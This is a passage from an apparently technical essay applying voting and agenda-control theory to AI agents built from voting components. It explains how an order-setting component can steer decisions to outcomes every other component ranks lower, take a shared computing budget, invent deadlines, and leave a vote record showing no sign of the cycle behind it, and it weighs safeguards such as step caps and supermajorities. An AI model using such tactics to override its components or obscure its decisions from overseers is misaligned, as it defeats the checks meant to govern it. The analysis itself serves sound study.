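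The problem is tractable when the weights are equal and the list of options is short. Bredereck and colleagues show that with a long list, it is hard even if the weights are equal. For a fixed order, deciding whether an option could still win is NP-complete under both the amendment and successive procedures. Deciding whether it must win is easy under the successive procedure but hard under the amendment procedure.

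A guarantee that some order will make an option win may not help the order-setting component much. The order that works may depend on the missing preferences, and a component that fixes the agenda in advance needs one order that works whatever those preferences turn out to be.

Blažej and colleagues study this stronger requirement for brackets. They give each pair a probability that one option beats the other, and look for a bracket in which the favourite wins with at least a target probability. If the target is 1, the favourite must win however the uncertain comparisons turn out. The problem is tractable if there are few uncertain pairs and if reversing a few of the certain results would remove every cycle among those results.

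The four-option example shows how a sequence can avoid an uncertain comparison. Suppose the order-setting component favors y but has no information on whether y beats w. In both brackets that y could win, y has to meet w, either in the first round or in the final. But if the order is w, x, z, y, then w beats x, z beats w, and y beats z, so y wins without meeting w.

If every comparison is noisy, a long chain becomes less reliable. Suppose the majority's choice wins each comparison with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The order z, y, x, w then gives w a 75.6% chance of winning (72.9% from all three comparisons going as planned, plus 2.7% from errors that happen to favor w). The order w, x, z, y gives y an 89.2% chance, because y faces only one comparison and beats both z and w, so it will probably win even if earlier comparisons go wrong.

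## How far an order can move a decision with several dimensions

The options so far have come from a fixed list, but in many decisions they differ by degree, so the order-setting component can also add new ones. For example, an agent writing a document must decide how long and how technical to make it, and there is always another version between any two. Voting theorists treat such options as points in a space with one dimension for each feature. Each component has an ideal point, the option it ranks first, and in the simplest model it prefers options closer to that point.

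With one dimension and an odd number of components, there is always a Condorcet winner. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, restates Duncan Black's 1948 result that the median component's ideal point beats every other option. If three components want documents of 2, 3 and 10 pages respectively, 3 pages wins, because the first two back it against anything longer and the last two against anything shorter.

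With two or more dimensions, there is almost never an option that no other option beats by majority vote. Suppose there is none, and that each component prefers options closer to its ideal point. McKelvey (1976) proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that a finite series of options then leads from any point in the space to any other, with each option beating the one before it. A component that sets the order, knows all the ideal points and faces components that don't look ahead can therefore get from any default to any outcome, even one that every component ranks below the default.

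The condition that every option loses to some other option is easy to meet. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that an option goes unbeaten only in special cases. If the number of components is odd and no two share an ideal point, an unbeaten option must be one of the ideal points, and the others must pair off on opposite sides of it along straight lines. Moving one of them slightly off its line is enough to break this pairing.

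An agent with an even number of components is slightly less open to control through the order of decisions. Four components in two dimensions always leave some option unbeaten. If their ideal points are the corners of a square, for example, the point where the diagonals cross is unbeaten. But Tovey (1991) proved in *The Instability of Instability* that the chance of an unbeaten option falls quickly as the number of components grows. With 22 randomly placed ideal points, it is below 1%.

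Requiring more than a simple majority also helps limit the effect of the order. Miller restates a theorem by Joseph Greenberg that in m dimensions, some option is always unbeaten if a change needs more than m/(m + 1) of the votes. That is more than two thirds in two dimensions and more than three quarters in three. For an agent with three components, either threshold requires unanimity.

Three years later, McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, dropped the assumption about distance. He required only that each component's scores change continuously across the space and that no two components have the same preferences in any small region. Except under very restrictive conditions, a series of majority votes can then lead from virtually any point to any other. This matters for agents because a criterion such as cost may have no ideal point,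 since cheaper is always better. The result also covers any rule under which exactly one side wins whenever the components split into two camps, including many weighted voting systems.

Norman Schofield's name is often attached to the same theorem, but Miller points out that Schofield's 1978 result is a different one, about paths that move without jumps. In two dimensions, such a path stays essentially within the region where no change would suit every component. In *Generic Instability of Majority Rule*, Schofield (1983) found that with smooth preferences and an odd number of components, there is almost always no unbeaten option in two or more dimensions. In three dimensions, the space divides into a finite number of regions, and majority votes can connect any two points in the same region. In four or more dimensions, there is only one region. With an even number of components, the required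 number of dimensions rises by one in each case.

### Three votes that leave every component worse off

The four-option example can be represented this way by placing the second component's ideal point at (0, 0), the third's at (1, 0) and the first's at (0.5, 0.866). These points form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. The default, z, is at its centre, 0.58 from each corner.

One way to find an option that beats the current one is to reflect the current one across the line through two components' ideal points. Each of those ideal points is as far from the mirror image as from the current option, so the two components are indifferent between the two options. A proposal just short of the mirror image is slightly closer to both ideal points, so both components back it, which gives it a majority of the three.

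| Option | Components on the mirror line | Mirror image | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | none (starting point) | (0.5, 0.289) | 0 |
| y | second and third | (0.5, −0.289) | 0.58 |
| x | first and second | (−0.5, 0.289) | 1.00 |
| w | first and third | (1.5, 1.443) | 1.53 |

If each proposal stops a thousandth short of the mirror image, the path reaches distances just under 0.58, 1.00 and 1.53. The last option, w, is about 2.08, 1.53 and 1.15 from the three ideal points, so every component prefers z to w. The components rank these four points as they ranked the options in the original example, and the order z, y, x, w is the one that made w win there. Here the rankings arise because each component prefers options closer to its ideal point, so they are less contrived than they may have looked.

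The path works because a vote doesn't record how much each component gains or loses. In each vote, the two supporters get closer to their ideal points by a thousandth at most, while the losing component ends up 0.58 further away in the first vote, 0.95 in the second and 1.50 in the third. An agent that added up the distances would reject all three moves. *Are Part Wise Comparisons Reliable?* similarly argues that comparing options in pairs can lose so much information that an engineering decision is demonstrably wrong.

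The gains can be larger than this. If each proposal stops 0.1 short of the mirror image, every supporter gains at least 0.04 in every vote. The path still ends 1.26 from the centre, at a point that all three components rank below z.

### Why there is always a way out

The general argument uses median lines, which are lines with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. Each side of the triangle is a median line, and so is any line through a corner that passes between the other two corners. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games* (2026) defines the yolk for any number of dimensions, with a ball instead of a circle and flat surfaces instead of lines.

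The yolk's centre is roughly in the middle of the ideal points. The yolk's radius, r, is zero if all the median lines meet at one point, which is Plott's balanced case. For the triangle, the yolk is the circle that just fits inside, with its centre at z and a radius of 0.289.

Miller explains that if the yolk's radius is above zero, at least three median lines touch its edge and form a triangle around it. Wherever the current option is, it lies on the same side of at least one of these lines as the yolk's centre. Reflecting the option across that line puts its image on the opposite side from the centre, and so further from the centre than the original. With an odd number of components, most ideal points lie on the line or beyond it, so a majority prefers a proposal just short of the image. The same step can then be repeated from the new point.

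An option loses to every point more than 2r closer to the yolk's centre. To reach a chosen target, the order-setting component can therefore keep moving outwards until the current option is more than 2r further out than the target, and then propose the target. In the triangle, w loses to every point within 0.94 of the centre, so four votes are enough to get from the centre to anywhere in that circle, which includes all three ideal points. Palfrey notes in *Richard Drummond McKelvey* that McKelvey's own proof was also constructive, with a recipe that a clever agenda setter could follow.

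### How many votes it takes

A path may exist but be too long to use. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) showed in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that the path's length depends on the size of the yolk.

Suppose the current option is at distance d from the centre of the yolk, which has radius r. Reflecting both the option and the centre across a median line preserves the distance between them, so their images are also d apart. The centre is at most r from the line, so its image is at most 2r from the centre itself. The image of the option is therefore at most d + 2r from the centre, and no option further out can win the next vote. After k votes, the distance is at most d + 2kr.

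For the triangle, this gives limits of 0.58, 1.15 and 1.73 after one, two and three votes. The path above reaches the limit on its first vote but falls short of it after that. Feld and colleagues mention that getting nearly as far as the two-vote limit in this triangle takes at least three votes, so the true limits can be tighter. To get from the centre to a point 10 units away, the order-setting component needs at least 18 votes. If the yolk had a radius of 0.05, the component would need at least 100.

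Moving inwards is much easier. Whatever the size of the yolk, at most two votes are needed to move from any default to any point closer to the yolk's centre. So a small yolk makes extreme outcomes hard to reach, but if the agent starts from a bad default, the component that sets the order can still choose from a wide range of moderate outcomes.

The rules for entering options also affect how far the outcome can move. If the default has to enter last, the outcome must either be the default or beat it directly, so it lies at most d + 2r from the centre, however many options come first. If the agenda is fixed in advance and the components look ahead, the limit is d + 4r.

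### Limiting the size of each step

The path through the triangle swings back and forth across the space, and each jump is twice as long as the one before (roughly 0.58, 1.15 and 2.31). Feld and colleagues therefore studied what happens when each new proposal must stay within some distance s of the current option.

In their geometry, the furthest point that one vote can reach is √(d² + 2rs) from the yolk's centre, as long as the cap is tight enough to matter. The bound comes from the halfway line, which crosses the midpoint between the current option and the proposal at right angles to the line joining them. If the two options are s apart and the centre is on the current option's side of the halfway line, the proposal's squared distance from the centre exceeds the current option's by 2s times the centre's distance from the halfway line. The proposal can win only if the median line parallel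 to the halfway line is on the proposal's side. The centre is within r of that median line, so it is at most r from the halfway line, and the difference in squared distance is at most 2rs.

They worked out the effect for a yolk of radius 1 and a cap of 6:

| Distance before the vote | Greatest distance after it | Outward gain as a share of the uncapped maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.000 | 100% |
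| 3 | 4.583 | 79% |
| 5 | 6.083 | 54% |
| 7 | 7.810 | 41% |
| 10 | 10.583 | 29% |
| 15 | 15.395 | 20% |
| 30 | 30.199 | 10% |

The cap has no effect at a distance of 2, but it restricts outward moves more as the option gets further out. Since each vote adds at most 12 to the squared distance, moving from a distance of 10 to 30 takes at least 67 votes, compared with at least 10 without the cap. The cap affects inward moves only by shortening them, so limiting step size could be a safeguard.

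### How large the yolk is likely to be

Feld and colleagues expected the yolk to be small compared with the spread of the ideal points, and for large groups they were mostly right. Miller and Godfrey (2008), in *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games*, bring together several sets of simulations. In those with ideal points scattered at random over a square with sides of 10, the yolk's average radius was 0.66 with 25 voters, 0.44 with 75, and about 0.175 with 701 to 1,001.

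But an agent may have only three or five components. The average radius starts to shrink only above about seven voters, and in small groups the radius varies a lot from one sample to the next. With several hundred voters, the average is about a quarter of what it is with 3 to 15. So the theorem is more of a concern for a small internal committee than for a legislature.

A large number of components doesn't guarantee a small yolk either. Miller gives an example with 435 ideal points in two clusters, one of 218 and one of 217. The yolk is much larger than for an unclustered group of the same size, and it sits against the inner edge of the larger cluster. If one ideal point moved from the larger cluster to the smaller one, the yolk would jump to the other side. Something similar could happen in an agent if half of its components were copies of one model and half were copies of another.

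### What an agent would have to be like

McKelvey's all-powerful agenda setter depends on several assumptions, and an internal process is likely to meet some of them better than others.

Myopic voting is probably the easiest condition to meet. A fixed criterion such as cost can't look ahead, and neither can a fresh model call such as an ODSA worker. Feld and colleagues add that when options appear one at a time, voters have no real alternative to backing the one they currently prefer. Foresight may not help much either, since *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) finds that a setter who picks each proposal after the previous vote can generally get its favourite option even from voters who look ahead.

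The order-setting component also needs the other components' rankings of the options. If those components are explicit scoring formulas, it may be able to calculate their rankings exactly. If they are model calls, it could test them on pairs of options before the real vote, which a committee chair can rarely do. However, an orchestrator like the one in ODSA receives only the returned solutions, so it would have to infer the rankings from those. A component's vote also may not follow its ranking. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), each language model has instructions to maximise the payoff of the group it represents, but it chooses its vote separately, and the vote counts even when it goes against that payoff.

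Sensitivity to tiny differences is more doubtful. Tovey studied voters who accept a change only if it brings them closer to their ideal points by some minimum amount. If that minimum is larger than the yolk's radius, nothing can beat the yolk's centre. In the triangle, a minimum of 0.08 is already enough, because no move from the centre gets more than 0.077 closer to two ideal points at once. Fixed-precision calculation has a similar effect, so components that score options in whole numbers may have such a minimum built in.

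But this protects only the centre, and the order-setting component may never propose it. Take three points on the sides of the triangle, (0.6, 0), (0.2, 0.346) and (0.7, 0.520). The second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. Every supporter gains at least 0.2 in each comparison, so requiring a minimum gain of 0.08 doesn't break the cycle. An agent that starts at one of these points and compares only the three of them can still be steered.

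Random errors in voting are another obstacle, though perhaps a limited one. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) models agents that always approve a proposal closer to their ideal point, and others that do so only with some probability. Suppose each component that gains almost nothing approves half the time, independently of the others, and the component that loses heavily never does. Each step of the triangle path then has a 25% chance of passing, and all three pass in a row only 1.6% of the time. But if a failed proposal leaves the current option in place and can come up again, the order-setting component needs only 12 proposals on average to complete the path.

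The remaining assumption is an unlimited supply of proposals. A cap on comparisons gives little protection if the yolk is large. With the triangle's yolk and a cap of 20 comparisons, like ODSA's, the upper limit on how far the decision can move is 11.5 times the length of a side. With a yolk radius of 0.02, the limit would be 0.8.

The proposals also have to be possible. The first step of the triangle path has a negative second coordinate, so it would be impossible if that dimension were the length of a document. An agent that chooses among a few finished candidates can't propose a point just short of a mirror image, so only the cycles among those candidates matter. The theorem fits best when an agent keeps revising quantities it can set freely, such as the amounts in a budget or the times in a schedule.

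## When the components foresee the later steps

The order z, y, x, w makes w win if the components vote myopically, but y wins if they look ahead and reason backward from the last vote. In the last vote, w beats x but loses to y and z. Choosing x over y in the second vote therefore means ending with w. The second and third components prefer y to w, so y survives, although x would beat y in a direct vote. If z had survived the first vote instead, it would have won, because x would again lead to w, and z beats w. The first vote therefore decides whether the final outcome is y or z, and y wins that vote.

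Game theorists call this backward induction. In the votes that actually take place, only the second component votes differently from a myopic voter. It votes against x, its favourite, because x would later lose to w, which it ranks last.

Foresight also protects a Condorcet winner on any fixed agenda of yes-or-no votes that includes it. At the last vote on any path where the Condorcet winner is still available, it wins. One vote earlier, at least one choice leads to it, and a majority prefers it to any other outcome. The same argument applies at each earlier vote, back to the first. Foresight therefore protects a Condorcet winner under the successive procedure too, where myopic voters can reject it. In the earlier example with the rankings a, b, c; b, a, c; and c, a, b, the third voter can see that rejecting a leads to b, so it accepts a, and a wins.

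*No Way Out* (Anesi and Yu, 2025) shows that this immunity to the agenda has a drawback for a committee that chooses repeatedly and learns about an option by trying it. Suppose the committee would choose Q now, but an outside group forces through P. The trial changes only what the members think of P, so Q still beats every option except possibly P, and the next choice must be P or Q. Anesi and Yu prove that if there is always a Condorcet winner, forcing P through once can never reduce the number of times the committee adopts P. Without a Condorcet winner, the trial might lead the committee to a third option and backfire. An agent whose choices don't depend on order could therefore still be a good target for someone able to override it once.

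### What a fixed agenda can achieve

A quicker way to find the foresighted result of an amendment agenda is to go through the order from back to front, keeping a provisional winner, which at first is the last entrant. Each earlier option takes over only if it beats every provisional winner so far. For the order z, y, x, w, the first provisional winner is w. Option x loses to w, so w stays. Option y beats w and takes over. Option z loses to y, so y is the result.

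Foresight reverses the advantage of entering late. When all the components look ahead, the last entrant can win only if nothing else on the agenda beats it. The last entrant wins in 18 of the 24 possible orders of the four options if the components are myopic, and in none if they all look ahead. With foresight, y wins in 12 orders, x and z in six each, and w in none.

Option w never wins because z covers it. An option is covered if it loses to some rival and also loses to everything that beats that rival. Here w loses to z, and the only option that beats z is y, which also beats w. Shepsle and Weingast (1981), in *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, studied what majority rule produces when everyone votes with full foresight. The main limit on a fixed amendment agenda, given in their 1984 article, is that the outcome can't be an option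 that the default covers.

The back-to-front method explains why. It considers the default last because the default is at the front of the order. If the default fails to take over, some provisional winner beats it, and the final outcome is either that winner or an option that beats that winner. So the outcome must beat the default directly or beat something that does, and an option covered by the default can do neither.

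The order-setting component likes x best among the remaining options, and it can get x by proposing x first and y second. In the last vote, y would beat z but lose to x. The first vote, officially between z and x, is therefore a choice between x and y. The first component likes z best, but keeping z would lead to y, its worst option, so it votes for x. The second component also votes for x, which passes by two votes to one. If the voters were myopic, the order-setting component would have to propose y first and x second to get x.

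If the agenda must include every option, even some uncovered options may be unable to win. *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control* (Banks, 1985) identifies exactly which options can win in that case, now called the Banks set. An option belongs to the set if it heads a chain in which each member beats all the later ones and no option outside the chain beats every member. The chain (x, y) qualifies x, since neither w nor z beats y. The option w does not qualify, because it can head only the chains (w) and (w, x), and z beats every member of both. Here the Banks set is x, y and z, the same as the uncovered set, but with more options it can be smaller.

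For options in a space, covering gives the earlier limit of d + 4r, where d is the default's distance from the centre of the yolk and r is the yolk's radius. A winning proposal is at most 2r further out than the option it replaces, so a point beyond d + 4r loses to the default and to everything that beats the default. In the triangle example, the default is at the centre and 4r is 1.15, so x, at a distance of 1.00, is within the limit and w, at 1.53, is outside it. Extra proposals don't extend this limit, but with myopic voters each one adds another 2r.

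The protection this offers depends on the size of the yolk. Shepsle and Weingast thought the constraint was loose enough that a setter could typically get something close to its favourite. Feld and colleagues object that Shepsle and Weingast's examples had only three voters, and that the yolk is usually smaller with more. An agent with three components resembles those examples, so Shepsle and Weingast's view may fit it better.

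The limit also applies only to the amendment procedure. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) argues that real agendas, including many in Congress, often take other forms, and that the order then has more influence even over strategic voters. The difference can be large under the successive procedure. Suppose the agent votes on w, then x, then y, accepts the first that gets a majority, and keeps z if all three fail. If the vote reaches y, y beats z. If it reaches x, x passes because it beats y, which would otherwise win. The opening vote is therefore a choice between w and x, and w wins. The order-setting component gets its favourite with a single vote, even though all three voting components rank the default above it.

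### Choosing each proposal after the previous vote

In the fixed agenda that leads to x, the threat of a later vote on y persuades the first component to give up z. A component that sets the order step by step can't commit to such a threat in advance.

Ali and colleagues prove that in many settings the order-setting component becomes all-powerful when the components foresee the later steps, though one might expect their foresight to weaken it. The proof uses what they call the favourite improvement on the current option, which is the option the order-setting component likes best among those that a majority prefers to the current one. If it likes none of them better than the current option, the favourite improvement is the current option itself. The favourite improvement on z is y, on y it is x, and on x it is w.

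In the last round, the order-setting component can do no better than propose the favourite improvement, which passes. With two rounds left, everyone can predict this, so the component can obtain the favourite improvement of whatever would otherwise have been the result. Each extra round applies the operation once more:

| Current option | Result with one round left | With two rounds left | With three or more |
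|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

With three rounds and z as the default, the component first proposes y. If the others reject y, z remains with two rounds left, and the table shows that the outcome will be x. If they accept y, the outcome will be w. The first and third components prefer w to x, so y passes. In the second round the proposal is x. Rejecting x leaves y with one round to go, which leads to x, while accepting it leads to w, so the same two components vote for it. In the last round they choose w over x directly.

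All three votes are in effect between w and x. In the first one, the first component votes to replace z, its favourite, with y, the option it ranks last. This is rational because, although both supporters of this change would rather keep z than end up with w, neither can prevent later proposals from replacing z.

Ali and colleagues show that every equilibrium of this game gives the same result, but the votes may differ. The order-setting component could propose w immediately. The final outcome would be w if the voters accepted it and x if they rejected it, so w would pass by two votes to one, even though all three voters prefer the default to w. A record of the agent's votes might then show one accepted proposal and no sign of the cycle behind it.

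The form of the procedure matters less here than it did for a fixed agenda. With the same number of rounds, the order-setting component gets the same outcome whether an accepted proposal ends the process or becomes the new default. Exceptions arise when the rules let some options end the process but not others.

### When there is always an improvement to propose

The path to w exists because, for every option except w, there is another option that both the order-setting component and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues call a decision with this property manipulable. For a finite list of n options without ties, and with at least n − 1 rounds, they prove that the order-setting component gets its favourite from every default if and only if the decision is manipulable.

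To see how this can fail, suppose that x beats w and z, w beats y, and the other pairs stay the same. Nothing that the order-setting component prefers to x can now beat x. If z is still in place in the last round, the component will propose x. The voters know this, so they reject any option that a majority likes less than x, however many rounds there are. With a fixed agenda, the component could have proposed w first and y second. Rejecting w would then have led to y, and since a majority prefers w to y, w would have won. Here x is a Condorcet winner, but the fixed agenda keeps it from winning by leaving it out.

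Manipulability is a demanding condition for an agent choosing among a few finished candidates. Among other things, the order-setting component's favourite must beat its second favourite in a direct vote, because the favourite is the only option that component prefers to the second. If every pairwise result were an independent coin flip, a list of four options would be manipulable about 33% of the time (1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8), and a very long list about 29% of the time.

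When the options are points in a space with at least three dimensions, the condition almost always holds. Ali and colleagues assume that everyone prefers points closer to their ideal point, and that no four ideal points, including the order-setting component's, lie in one plane. (With more than three dimensions, this has to hold for every choice of three.) Any current option lies on a plane at right angles to the direction of the order-setting component's ideal point. A majority will prefer some small sideways step within this plane, and the step takes the order-setting component barely further from its ideal point. If that point is 1 unit away, a sideways step of 0.01 adds only about 0.00005 to the distance. Adding a much smaller step towards the ideal point leaves the order-setting component closer to it overall, and if this second step is small enough, the majority still gains too.

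In two dimensions, the sideways steps lie along a single line. If the current option is already at the median position on that line, no majority prefers to move either way. Manipulability always fails in two dimensions if the order-setting component's ideal point is outside the smallest convex shape that contains all the voters' ideal points. That component can therefore gain by adding a third issue to a decision, even an issue that is already settled the way it prefers.

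With three dimensions and enough rounds, the order-setting component can reach its ideal point or come as close as it likes, even if that point is far away and the voters nearly agree with one another. A fixed agenda would keep the result close to the default in that situation. The number of rounds still limits the outcome, however. The outcome of k rounds is the end of a chain of at most k majority wins, so Feld and colleagues' limit of d + 2kr also applies to foresighted components.

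Control is even easier when the order-setting component can propose to transfer resources among the components. Suppose three components hold 30 units each of a computing budget, the order-setting component holds none, and each wants as much as possible. If one round remains, the order-setting component can take one component's 30 units and give the other two a tiny increase for their votes. Applying the same step to that result brings it to about 60 units, and a third application to about 90. So three rounds are enough to take almost everything, even though the voters foresee it. In general, if a proposal needs q votes out of n, the order-setting component needs at most n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up. That is three rounds for a simple majority of three components, and five if four out of five must agree.

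The argument fails if a component has a veto, because the component that sets the order then needs its support in every round. The argument also requires something that all the components value and can transfer to one another. Computing time might qualify if the components are subagents with their own tasks, but giving more of it to a component that applies a fixed safety criterion won't change which proposals that component supports.

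### Deadlines and unlimited reconsideration

All these results assume that the process stops after a known number of rounds. Ali and colleagues contrast this with models by Diermeier and Fong and by Anesi and Seidmann, in which the agent can always reconsider. In one version, the process ends only when the order-setting component proposes the current option again or the voters reject a proposal. Under this rule, if z is the default in the four-option example, the order-setting component can get only y.

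Once w is the current option, the order-setting component keeps it. If x is the current option, the component proposes w, and w passes. So the voters know that moving from y to x would soon lead to w. A majority prefers y to w, so they reject both x and w, and y stays. Starting from z, they accept y because they know it will last.

A deadline helps the order-setting component because it makes the last proposal final. If the component offers x in the last round, it can't replace x with w afterwards. So x is the voters' alternative in the earlier rounds, and they prefer w to x. Without a deadline, the component can't credibly promise to stop at x.

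Ali and colleagues prove that, for finite lists without ties, more rounds never hurt the order-setting component as long as their number is fixed, but an unlimited number is never better for it than a single round. The order-setting component may therefore gain by inventing a deadline. An uncertain deadline does little to protect the voters if they learn the date early enough. If the components are dividing something like the computing budget under simple majority rule, three rounds' notice is enough for the order-setting component to take it all.

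Foresight complicates the case for capping the number of comparisons. A cap limits how far the result can move when the components are myopic. If they look ahead, a cap of one round still limits the outcome to options that beat the default, but a cap of several rounds may give the order-setting component more control than no cap would.

### Do real voters look ahead?

Laboratory experiments suggest that people often don't foresee the later steps, at least at first. Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, had committees vote on a fixed sequence of two-way choices. Members voted myopically at first and more strategically with experience. Keeping the same preferences from one meeting to the next encouraged strategic voting more than publicly announcing how many voters had each type of preference. Herzberg and Wilson (1988), in *Results on Sophisticated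 Voting in an Experimental Setting*, also ran laboratory experiments with a simplified agenda, and their findings contradicted the general claim that strategic voting is ubiquitous.

*Agendas and Strategic Voting* (Holt and Anderson, 1999) turns the problem into a classroom exercise about which public projects to fund. Several agendas produce a voting cycle and too much spending, and the students work out in discussion how to manipulate the result. The exercise works with as few as seven students and takes 30 to 45 minutes, so the idea isn't hard to grasp once people talk about it.

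An agent's components may well have stable rankings over many decisions, the condition that most helped Eckel and Holt's subjects become strategic. But those subjects could learn from that stability because they remembered earlier meetings. A model call with no memory can't learn this way. Components seem more likely to become strategic if they keep a record of past decisions or if developers train them over many rounds with the same partners.

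Eckel and Holt note that the agenda setter can control the decision if it is known whether the voting is myopic or strategic. The four-option example shows why a setter with a fixed agenda needs to know this:

| Proposals, starting from z | Result if the components are myopic | Result if they look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| y, then x, then w | w | y |
| x, then y | y | x |

If the order-setting component guesses wrong about whether the components are all myopic or all foresighted, it gets y whichever mistake it makes. Choosing step by step removes this risk, since the proposals y, x and w all pass in both cases.

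Ali and colleagues suspect that when only some voters look ahead, the result depends on which ones do, and the example supports this. Suppose the first component is myopic, while the other two look ahead and know that the first does not. The first component always votes to keep z, its favourite, so any change needs both of the others. The third component likes y best and can see that if z survives until the last round, y will replace it. It therefore rejects every earlier proposal that would lead to a different outcome, and the agent ends with y, however many rounds there are. Apart from the order-setting component, the loser is the myopic component, which ranks y last. With foresight, it would have ended up with w, its second choice.

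Control over the order doesn't always matter in practice. Casella (2011), in *Agenda control as a cheap talk game*, studied committees that vote on a known series of separate proposals. Each member has one vote per proposal and a single bonus vote to use on any of them. In the experiments, letting a chair choose the order made no practical difference to what members earned. But in that design, accepting one proposal doesn't eliminate another, so the chair has no cycle to exploit.

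There is still little direct evidence on language models. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, designed a benchmark for strategic voting but have not yet reported how any language model performs on it. The benchmark consists of 600 small elections with five voters and three to five options, under five voting rules. In half of them, the model could get a better result by misreporting its ranking or its list of approved options. The model sees all the other ballots, and a program checks every ballot the model could have cast. With four models and four ways of wording the instructions, a full run would produce 9,600 responses.

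So far there are only baselines. A random ballot improves the result in 22.01% of the elections where an improvement is possible, so a model has to do clearly better than that to show any strategic skill. In the elections where honesty is already best, a random ballot differs from the honest one 92.76% of the time. One of the four prompts tells the model to vote by its true ranking, and another tells it to get the best winner it can. Comparing them should help distinguish whether a model can vote strategically from whether it does so without being told to.

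Even a high score would not show that a model looks ahead on an agenda, because the benchmark tests only one ballot in one election, with all the other ballots visible. Looking ahead in the four-option example takes only a short calculation, which a current model could probably do if the prompt contained the rankings and the remaining agenda. But a worker in ODSA, for example, receives neither.

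## Settling the parts of a decision one after another

Agents often build a plan piece by piece instead of comparing complete plans. Suppose an agent that maintains a piece of software must decide whether to redesign its interface (A) and whether to move its data to a new database (B). Write YN for yes on A and no on B. The three voting components rank the four plans like this:

| Component | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
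|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | YY | NN | YN | NY |
| Second | YN | NN | NY | YY |
| Third | NY | NN | YN | YY |

The first component's top choice is both changes, the second's is only the redesign, and the third's is only the new database. All three rank NN (neither change) second, so NN beats each of the other plans by two votes to one.

If the components are myopic, each votes for the side that contains its favourite plan. When the redesign comes first, the first and second components vote yes. The second and third then vote against the new database, and the agent ends with YN. When the database comes first, the first and third components vote yes, the second and third then reject the redesign, and the agent ends with NY. The order-setting component can therefore choose between YN and NY, but it can't get NN, because the first vote eliminates that plan in either order.

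Foresight solves the problem here. If A is decided first, components that reason backwards can see that a yes on A leads to YN and a no leads to NN. The first and third components prefer NN, so they vote no. If B is decided first, a yes on B leads to NY and a no leads to NN, and the first and second components vote no. The agent ends with NN in both orders because NN is the Condorcet winner.

Holding both votes at once would remove the order-setting component's influence but give a worse result. Two of the three components favour each change, so the agent would make both, even though two components rank that plan (YY) last and it loses to every other plan. Conitzer and colleagues describe a similar case in which thirty voters decide whether to build a swimming pool and a tennis court. If they vote on both at once, they build both, which is the worst outcome for two thirds of them.

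If myopic components judged each side by its worst plan instead of its best, the agent would end with NN in both orders. Lang and Xia (2009) note in *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains* that experiments give the more optimistic assumption some support, but they still consider it arbitrary.

### When the order cannot matter

The order matters in this example because a component's view of one change can depend on whether the other is made. The first component wants the redesign only if the data also moves. A component with separable preferences, by contrast, has the same view of each sub-decision however the others turn out.

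If all the components have separable preferences, each sub-decision gets the same votes whether it comes early or late. The agent therefore ends with the same plan whatever order it holds the votes in, or if it holds them all at once.

Xia and colleagues prove that foresight makes no difference in this case when every sub-decision is a yes-or-no question. In the last vote, the majority makes the same choice whatever came before. So in the second-to-last vote, the two possible final plans differ only in the sub-decision at hand, and a component that looks ahead votes as a myopic one would. The same argument applies to each earlier vote.

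The resulting plan also does fairly well against other complete plans. Kadane (1972) proved in *On Division of the Question* that this plan is the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise belongs to the top cycle. Any other plan can be turned into this one by changing its parts one at a time to what the majority wants. Each change wins a majority vote, so a chain of wins leads from the majority's plan to every other plan.

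But a plan in the top cycle can still be poor. In an example from Lang and Xia, five voters with separable preferences face two yes-or-no issues. Two want only the first proposal, two want only the second, and one wants both. Each proposal passes by three votes to two, but the four who want only one proposal care more about avoiding the other than about getting the one they want, so they would all rather have neither than both. In *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer study such failures, where a plan that follows the majority on every issue may itself lack majority support.

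Kadane gives an example in which every voter opposes the combined result. There are three voters and three proposals, and each proposal taxes a different voter a dollar and gives the other two thirty cents each. Every proposal passes by two votes to one. Each voter then pays a dollar and receives sixty cents, so all three end up forty cents worse off than if nothing had passed.

### Bundling as a form of agenda control

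In the tax example, changing the order of the proposals doesn't affect the outcome, but combining them into a single vote does. If all three are combined, every voter rejects the package. If only the first two are combined, the first two voters reject the package, because each would lose seventy cents, and then pass the third proposal. The third voter pays a dollar, and the other two gain thirty cents each. The order-setting component can determine which voter pays by choosing which two proposals to combine.

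Some parliamentary rules limit this power. Under *Robert's Rules of Order*, a widely used American manual, any member can demand that a motion on several independent subjects be split. Kadane studied what would happen if the chair split every amendment automatically. With separable preferences, some series of amendments then leads from any starting plan to the majority's plan, after which no further amendment can pass. In the tax example, automatic splitting would make it impossible to escape the plan that everyone dislikes. A motion to repeal all three taxes would become three motions, and each would fail by two votes to one.

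Bundling may also matter in real votes. Kadane lists nine American states that put new constitutional provisions to a popular vote between 1967 and 1969. Five submitted everything as a single package, and all five packages failed. The other four submitted their provisions in parts, and 35 of the 37 parts passed. Kadane attributes the difference to each provision having a few strong opponents, whose votes a package combined. Nine states are a small sample, though, and those that chose a single package may have differed in other ways.

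### Voting on one dimension at a time

When options are points in a space, a proposal that changes several dimensions at once can lead the agent almost anywhere. In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, Shepsle (1979) considered votes that may each change only one dimension. The agent's components then choose along a line, where the median position wins. Shepsle called the result a structure-induced equilibrium. Other points may still beat it in a direct vote, but the rules don't allow them to be proposed.

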